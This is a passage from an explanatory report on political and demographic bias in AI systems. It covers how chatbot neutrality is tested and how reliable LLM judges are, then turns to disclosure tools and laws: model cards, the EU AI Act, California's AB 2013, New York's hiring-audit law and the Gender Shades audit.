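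This average is small, but some individual answers changed a lot. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3. Only two of the 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for made such a recommendation. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised. The researchers call their figures preliminary.

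Tests that don't use real accounts can't find this effect, and even tests that do could miss it. If answers to Democrats move slightly left and answers to the same number of Republicans move equally far right, the average answer doesn't change. It is also unclear whether the effect would breach the US order, because OpenAI may not have intended it, but users didn't ask for it and probably couldn't see it.

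### Why the results for GPT and Grok conflict

Taken together, the tests seem to describe several different versions of the same two products.

| | GPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: paired requests | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Schaul: open questions | Mostly left-leaning arguments | More left-leaning than right-leaning arguments |
| Bruinsma and colleagues: Swedish texts | Mostly balanced | Conservative on migration, crime and gender |
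| 林: forced votes | 97% Democratic | 92% Republican |

Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Grok 4, and Convovo tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 almost a year later. Anthropic ran GPT-5 without a system prompt, although it found that system prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness.

But all four results could be true of a single model, because the tests measure different things. Paired requests test whether a model writes equally well for both parties, while forced votes test which party it picks. A good speechwriter can write equally well for both and still vote for the same one at every election. Which test matters more depends on how the model is used. An agency that wants help drafting letters has little reason to care how its model would vote, whereas a service that answers voters' open questions should worry about which arguments its model offers unprompted.

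The political centre also differs between countries. Many Americans would see a text supporting tax-funded health care for everyone as left-wing, but hardly anyone in Sweden would find it unusual.

Results also depend heavily on which model is the judge, because nearly all these tests use one language model to rate another. Amayuelas and colleagues had three models grade the same pairs of texts for even-handedness. The share they called even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2%, a wider gap than the one between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Anthropic's test. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found a much larger difference when four models rated encyclopedia articles about 1,394 politicians. DeepSeek called 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude called 25% neutral.

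The judges agreed more on comparisons. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia, the encyclopedia Grok writes, less neutral than Wikipedia. The three judges of even-handedness also agreed on which topics were worst and which side got better help. It is therefore safer to trust a judge's finding that one model is more even-handed than another on the same requests than its finding that a model is 95% even-handed.

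### Approximate neutrality

A model may be unable to satisfy every test of neutrality if the tests rest on different ideas of what neutrality is. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in a 2025 paper, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, that complete neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable. People disagree about what neutrality is, and a model's training data, design and users all introduce leanings.

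A chatbot can treat two candidates the same way and still favor one of them. If a rich candidate is running against a poor one and the chatbot writes speeches for both, it helps the poor candidate more, because the rich one already has speechwriters. If it refuses both, it preserves the rich candidate's advantage. Few people would also want a chatbot to be neutral between holding elections and abolishing them.

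Fisher and colleagues still propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that it can be a matter of degree. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system and one to the range of systems people can choose from. The evidence from the tests helps show the drawbacks of four of these approaches.

- **Refusing to answer.** The ChatGPT and Grok apps did this when asked whom to vote for. Refusals can be lopsided too, however. In *Clash of Languages*, models refused requests to argue against a position almost three times as often as requests to argue for it.
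- **Presenting several reasonable views.** Gemini mostly did this in the Washington Post's test. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable.
- **Telling users about a lean.** This fits the exception in the US order, but a developer can only disclose a lean it has found, and the effect of memory differs from one user to the next.
- **Relying on a variety of models.** GPT's Democratic votes and Grok's Republican ones might roughly cancel out across the whole market. A person who uses only one of them would still hear one side.

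Accepting approximate neutrality could give developers an easy excuse, since they could call any lean approximately neutral. Setting a tolerance before testing addresses this problem. The US memorandum doesn't set one, and neither does the Department of Energy's clause, though the clause lets the department withhold payment over a material failure. A contractor whose model treats 5% of pairs unevenly can't tell from the contract whether it has complied.

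### When the facts favour one side

Balance and truth can also conflict. Suppose one user asks for research showing that people are the main cause of global warming, and another asks for research showing that they aren't. An honest model will have much more evidence to give the first user. A grader who looks for equal depth and equally strong evidence will mark the two answers as uneven, and the model could avoid this only by exaggerating the weak case or leaving out part of the strong one. The Department of Energy's clause has the same problem, since it requires factual accuracy and also forbids favouring any "viewpoint".

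Vlahos and colleagues used a definition, adapted from Wikipedia's rules, that handles this better. A neutral article presents the significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion, doesn't exaggerate fringe views and doesn't state seriously contested claims as facts. By that standard, the shorter answer to the second user is the neutral one. Anthropic similarly says it wants Claude to stay accurate on every topic and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

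A developer could easily abuse this defence by claiming that every lean in its model reflects the facts. In a study by Amayuelas and colleagues, the judge found that 14.5% of pairs were uneven, and that the better help went to the side in favour 11.5 times as often as to the side against. The most uneven topics were gender, immigration and climate change. The climate requests asked for texts supporting or opposing environmental policies, and a person can oppose a carbon tax without denying that the planet is warming. Facts about the climate therefore don't justify writing that person a weaker essay, and they don't explain the gap on immigration.

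Testers can reduce the problem by separating factual questions from questions about what ought to happen. They can score answers to the first kind for accuracy against the best evidence, and answers to the second for even-handedness. Many political questions combine the two. The Princeton researchers had users ask how the tariffs had affected the country, and an accurate account of prices and jobs may well help one party. Because the researchers compared the answers each user got with and without memory, any slant that came from the facts should appear in both and cancel out. If they had scored only a single answer, they would have counted that slant as bias.

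The sorting is open to dispute, because people on both sides tend to think the facts have settled the questions they care about. A tester can at least ask people from each side to sort the questions separately, before they see any answers, and publish the questions they sorted differently.

### Testing a chatbot before buying it

Suppose a public library wants a chatbot to answer questions about a referendum on rent control, and two vendors describe their products as neutral. The library should test each product as visitors will use it, with the same system prompt, search and memory settings, because a model can behave quite differently without them. If many visitors speak Spanish, half the questions should be in Spanish.

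The library can then write matched requests from supporters and opponents, with many different wordings, and have the same judge grade both products' answers. If one product is even-handed on 95% of pairs and the other on 90%, the library needs about 430 pairs per product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A test should also count which side the uneven pairs favour. If a product treats 20 pairs unevenly and 16 of those favour the supporters of rent control, chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about one time in 85. A product with 30 uneven pairs, 15 on each side, would get a lower score for even-handedness but might be the better choice for a referendum.

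Before relying on the judge, the library could ask a few supporters and a few opponents to grade a sample of the pairs. If the two groups agree with each other but not with the judge, the library needs a different judge. If they disagree with each other, it will have to decide which group's grades to follow and accept complaints from the other. The results apply only to the versions it tested, so the library should also copy a term from the Department of Energy's clause that requires contractors to give notice before making changes likely to affect neutrality.

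## What disclosing data and design choices can and cannot fix

A library that tests two chatbots can find out how each answers questions about rent control, but not why one favours landlords. That depends on the developers' choices of training text, filters and raters, which outsiders learn about only if someone publishes them. Many proposals for dealing with bias therefore start with disclosure, and some have become law.

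### Datasheets and model cards

Electronic components come with datasheets that list their operating conditions and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that dataset creators provide something similar by answering questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who distributes and maintains it. Creators would also explain, for example, whether the data is a sample of a larger set, why any information is missing, and who collected the data and how much they were paid. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions so that a yes or no is not enough. They want creators to read the questions before collecting data, while the plan is still easy to change, and they oppose automating the answers because much of the benefit comes from thinking them through.

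A model card serves a similar purpose for a trained model, in one or two pages. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the card list the model's version and type, its intended uses, unsuitable uses, performance measures and decision threshold. It also suggests breaking the results down by group and by combinations of groups.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" uses a lawsuit to explain why results should be reported for combinations of groups, such as Black women. Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women lost the case against General Motors in 1976. The judges reasoned that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for factory jobs, so it couldn't be discriminating against Black women. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A model card with one row for women and another for Black people could similarly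 hide a model's poor performance for Black women.

Both documents rely on the honesty and knowledge of whoever fills them in. Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains or that the data measures what it should. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may be unable to describe its training data in detail and don't expect it to reveal proprietary methods. Even so, model cards are now common enough that US agencies ask language model vendors for one or something similar.

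### A card for the CV tool

Neither proposal has a section for the options that developers rejected, although these can show clearly what the developers valued. The delivery company could combine the two documents and add a column for rejected options.

| | What the company chose | What it rejected, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Choosing whom to interview for depot supervisor. Not for promotions or dismissals. | Rejecting applicants with no human check, because the tool can't read unusual careers. |
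| Target | A manager's rating of "good" after one year. | Accidents and staff turnover, because only a quarter of the depots kept records. |
| Training data | 4,000 past hires. Nothing on how rejected applicants would have done. | Hiring a random sample of borderline applicants, because of the cost. |
| Labels | One rating per person, from that person's own manager. | A second rater, because few other people had seen the work. |
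| Categories | Reasons for a gap: study, illness, unemployment, caring. | The first three alone, because they recorded carers as ill or unemployed. |
| Features | Years supervising and years out of work. Sex is not a feature. | Leaving out years out of work, because accuracy fell from 72% to 71%. |
| Threshold | 0.6, because managers had no time for more interviews. | 0.5, which would have meant twice as many interviews. |
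| Results | Of applicants rated good, the tool picks 74% of men, 58% of women, and 31% of women with a gap. | Reporting only the 72% overall accuracy, because it hides these differences. |

The entry on features is probably the most useful. It shows that the company had a model that ignored employment gaps and was only one percentage point less accurate, but rejected it. Nobody could have discovered that from the finished model's weights. An applicant's lawyer would want to know how many more women the rejected model would have picked, since in the United States a less discriminatory alternative can decide the case. The company's own lawyers will also realize this, and may advise the developers not to record such choices.

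The card can't show whether the managers were prejudiced, though a careful reader would notice that the target, the labels and the results all depend on the managers' opinions.

### What the law requires now

The main disclosure laws that took effect in the past two years apply to the models behind chatbots and image generators, so they don't cover the CV tool. Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who offers a general-purpose model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form this summary must take. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers who scrape the web must list the sites that supplied the most data.

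The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

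California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to a court's description quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), developers of generative AI that Californians can use must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics. These include where the data came from, whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work, and how the developer cleaned it. None of the twelve is about which groups of people are missing from the data. Legislators wrote the law largely with copyright and privacy in mind, and it helps people looking for bias only indirectly.

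Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block California's training data law days before it took effect. xAI argues that datasets are trade secrets, valuable because they aren't public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). IAPP reports that the company also claims the law violates its constitutional rights, including freedom of speech. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026). xAI appealed. CAIDP, a group that supports the law, expected the appeal court's opinion before the end of 2026 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*).

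xAI has a point about the details. The exact mixture of sources and the settings of the filters can take months of expensive experiments to find, and a rival could copy them in an afternoon. But a developer can summarise its data without giving the recipe. Secrecy also has a cost that the trade-secret argument leaves out. Researchers could show how C4's banned-word filter treated African American English only because Google had published how it made the dataset. If a company has a similar filter today and keeps it secret, people outside the company have no way to check it.

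### Later dates for high-risk systems

The CV tool falls under the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which require documentation of the data, design and tests. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Kind of system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring, education, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
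| AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

A private company may be able to avoid the rules for longer. Cooley explains that if a supplier lawfully sells a type of system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type afterwards without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The supplier of a CV tool therefore has a reason to release it by November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, including, unfortunately, ones that would remove a bias.

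### The draft standard on bias

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and correct it, but *Standardised bias?* points out that it leaves much of the technical detail to European standards bodies. Their draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026 and may still change. Under the draft, as Napolitano describes it, a provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Next, before running any tests, it chooses a measure of bias for each risk, justifies the choice, and sets the largest error it will tolerate. It records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

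The order matters because a provider that has already seen the results can choose a measure that favors its system. With the hiring tool for applicants in blue and red shoes, a provider that calculated the results first could publish only correct figures and still leave out every measure except the two on which the tool did well.

According to Napolitano, the draft also requires the provider to show that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming so until someone proves otherwise. This makes more difference than it may seem to. Suppose the delivery company will tolerate a gap of five percentage points between the true positive rates of women and men. It tests the tool on 200 good supervisors of each sex and finds that it picks 80% of both. The measured gap is zero, but the margin of error, if the company accepts a 5% risk of passing a tool whose real gap is just at the limit, is

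1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 6.6 percentage points

So the real gap could easily be more than five points, and the company hasn't shown that the tool is acceptable. To show that, it would need to test about 350 people of each sex, even if the measured gap were zero. If the law presumed the tool acceptable, the company could pass by testing 20 people, because hardly any gap in so small a sample could be distinguished from chance. The draft may not prescribe this particular calculation, but putting the burden of proof on the provider requires one like it.

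The draft also has weaknesses. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, describes the draft's scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their specification. A provider that sees nothing wrong with favouring people without employment gaps might therefore not count this as bias. The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing what happens to people afterwards. A test of output would have missed the harm in the radiotherapy example, where the model's ranking of patients improved as more of them died.

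Applicants won't see the bias profile either. Napolitano objects that it is shared only between the provider and the authorities, and that most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. A woman the tool rejects will have no right to know in advance which measure the company chose or how large a gap it accepted.

A developer may be franker about rejected options in a document that only a regulator will read. The column in the CV tool's card would probably be emptier if the company had to post it online. But a regulator needs enough staff to read thousands of such profiles, and nobody outside would know if it left them unread. Providers could publish the measure, the tolerance and the result, which fit into a few lines and reveal very little that a competitor could use, and give the rest only to the authorities.

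### How much companies disclose

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score AI companies every year on how much they publish about their main models. The average score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and what happens after they release a model. The 13 companies formed three clusters, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford University, 2025).

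The scores of 58 and 40 aren't directly comparable. Stanford HAI notes that the researchers changed their criteria in 2025, and they also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some of the decline must be real, because Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it is hard to believe that the new criteria alone caused that drop.

*GPAI Training Transparency*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, tracks the training-data summaries that the EU requires. The group has found 80 summaries and lists another 46 models that seem to need one. Of the 64 summaries it has graded, 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness. Apertus, a Swiss public project, got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C.

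Much of what the companies published would be of little use to an investigator. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL's researchers complain that they found some summaries almost by accident. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without saying which version. None named the sites its own crawlers had visited, although the template asks for them. Some wrote that they "may use" a filter, which leaves open whether they did. AIAL assesses the summaries mainly from the point of view of people whose work is in the data, so its grades don't measure how much the summaries reveal about bias. But anyone who wanted to repeat the C4 study on a current model would also need to know which version of the archive and which filters the provider used.

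IBM had the highest score in the transparency index, yet four of its Granite models are on AIAL's list of models without a summary. That list is preliminary, and the index covers many other things, such as how a company handles risk. But a transparency score is still a proxy, so a buyer who wants to know about the training data should look for the data documentation itself.

Model cards are also often incomplete. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a wide gap between the original proposal and the cards that developers had published. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. About three-quarters described the training, but fewer than one in five had filled in the limitations or evaluation section. Developers evidently find it easier to describe what they did than to report how well it worked or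 where it fails, which is what a buyer needs to know. Many of these models are hobby projects, however, so the figures are weak evidence about products that companies sell to employers.

### New York's law on hiring tools

New York City has tried something closer to what the CV tool needs. Since July 2023 its Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year, post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates, for each sex and ethnic group and for combinations of them,

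impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 45% of one group and 24% of another, the second group's ratio is 24 / 45 = 0.53. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, but US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.53 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue.

In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The employers that posted nothing were not necessarily breaking the law. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a bad ratio can conclude that its managers rely mostly on their own judgement and publish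 nothing. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer that breaks the law from one to which it doesn't apply, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller reported that the city agency in charge had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The agency had relied largely on complaints, and it had received two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because an applicant who gets no interview usually doesn't know that a program was involved, and employers left out the notice that would have told her.

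### When publicity worked

Disclosure has a much better record in the case of *Gender Shades*, although there it was outsiders who did the disclosing. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017, and published them with the companies' names the following February. In August 2018 Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the companies' new versions. They also tested Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates:

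| | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | Everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months, and each improved most for darker-skinned women without losing overall accuracy. The researchers had not given the companies the portraits, which makes it less likely that developers trained their programs just to pass the test.

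The table shows that in 2018 Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, were still selling programs about as bad for darker-skinned women as the ones it had criticised. The figures don't quite show that the companies named in that audit improved more than these two, because nobody had measured them in 2017. Amazon and Kairos may have improved just as fast from a worse start.

This audit had several advantages that New York's law lacks. It compared rivals on the same test, which gave each a commercial reason not to come last. The press covered it widely. The companies could also fix the problem with better data, without giving up a product or changing its purpose. By contrast, when Amsterdam was unusually open about its welfare model, people learned a lot about the bias, but nobody found a reliable way to remove it.

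IBM's response also shows that two honest disclosures can differ. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM counted only answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. A customer who acted on every answer would have seen an error rate much closer to 17.0%. Readers of a model card therefore need to know which cases the developer left out of an error rate.

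The audit led companies to correct the errors it measured. IBM built a more diverse dataset from photographs on Flickr, whose owners had never agreed to their use in face recognition. The new programs still sorted everyone into two sexes without asking them. In June 2020, after the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face-recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling their programs to the police, at least for a time. By then the companies had faced years of criticism over how the police might use the software, and greater accuracy did not address that criticism.

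### Seeing a system and controlling it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people expect too much of transparency. They think that seeing inside a system often doesn't lead to understanding it, and that understanding it often doesn't make it possible to hold somebody responsible, though advocates of transparency usually assume both.

Google's engineers had full access to the photo program that labelled Black people as gorillas, and they still couldn't say exactly where the fault was. A system that keeps learning may also change before anyone has finished studying it. And a company can hide something by releasing so much information that nobody finds it.

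The second step fails when nobody has the power or the will to act. Exposure works by shaming businesses, and some can tolerate a lot of shame. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, who trade in personal information and have so far survived demands to be open about it. Transparency also relies on individuals to find the documents, understand them and take their custom elsewhere, but a jobseeker can't choose which program reads her CV. Openness can also hurt people who have reasons to stay hidden. Ananny and Crawford conclude that investigators should spend less effort looking inside the program and more on studying the whole system of people, rules and machines around it.

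Anyone who read the published weights of Austria's model for jobseekers would probably have guessed wrongly whether its predictions for young women in Vienna were too high or too low. Only comparing those predictions with what happened to people revealed the errors.

Defenders of disclosure usually reply that it is necessary for both understanding and control, even if it guarantees neither. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief in support of California's law, argues that large companies control what the public knows about their systems, and that transparency laws can break this monopoly. The Austrian case also supports disclosure. If the developers had kept the formula secret, critics could not have pointed out that it counted caring duties only against women, and testing error rates would not have revealed it.

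Outsiders can often detect a disparity without any disclosure. Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the right to use products that were already on sale, and Global Witness exposed the disparity in Facebook's job adverts by buying some. But outsiders usually can't explain a disparity without more information. *Gender Shades* couldn't establish whether the training data caused the disparities it reported, and researchers needed a hospital's own records to trace the care-management algorithm's fault to the outcome it was designed to predict. Disclosure therefore matters most for finding the cause and for showing that a company could have chosen differently.

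Ananny and Crawford could accept all of this, since they call transparency insufficient, not useless. The remaining disagreement is about what to ask for first. *Transparent to whom?* argues that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to examine what is disclosed. The *Gender Shades* results had such an audience in journalists, customers and civil rights groups, but New York's audit summaries mostly did not. Before requiring another document, legislators could sensibly ask who will read it and what that person will be able to do as a result.

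### What has to come with disclosure

An auditor needs access to the system and to individual records, because a summary contains only the comparisons that somebody thought to make. Lighthouse Reports found the disparity for full-time parents in Amsterdam because the city agreed to run tests that the journalists had written. The auditor also needs to be independent of the developer and to have enough time to try groups and measures that aren't in the bias profile.

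A person who gets a bad decision needs a way to contest it. European data protection law gives people the right to challenge significant decisions that a machine makes alone, and to have a human review them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that these rights can apply to a credit score if the lender relies heavily on it. Napolitano points out that the case reached the court because one person challenged a refusal of credit. Rejected job applicants seldom know there is anything to challenge. Even when they do, a successful appeal changes one decision and leaves the threshold unchanged, so somebody has to count the appeals and look for a pattern.

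Neither remedy does much for the driver whose employer correctly inferred that she was pregnant. An auditor would find the software accurate, so she would have no mistake to contest. She needed the company to decide beforehand not to make that inference. Developers usually write a model card after building the model, when it is late to ask whether anyone should build it. The entry on intended use could still help if developers had to draft it before building the model and explain why they would not leave the decision to a person, a simple rule or a lottery.

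| Problem | Does disclosure reveal it? | Does disclosure correct it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing groups | Usually, if the developer publishes who is in the data and the error rates for each group | Sometimes, when customers and rivals are watching | Outside tests, and new data from people who have agreed to provide it |
| Poor target | Partly. Readers can see that the model predicts cost or a manager's rating, but not how far that is from need or good work | No | Access for auditors to a second, independent measure, and then a new target |
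| Contested category | Readers can see the list, but not whom it fits badly unless the developer also publishes the labellers' disagreements | No | A say for the people in the categories, a way to change a wrong label, or dropping the category |
| Error trade-off | Yes, if the developer publishes the threshold and both kinds of error for each group | No, because someone still has to decide which mistakes are worse | Tolerances set before testing, a named person who answers for them, and a right to contest decisions |
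| Harm from correct classification | Rarely. Error rates look good, though a statement of intended use may give a warning | No, and publishing the method may help others to copy it | Legal limits on use, or a decision not to build the system |
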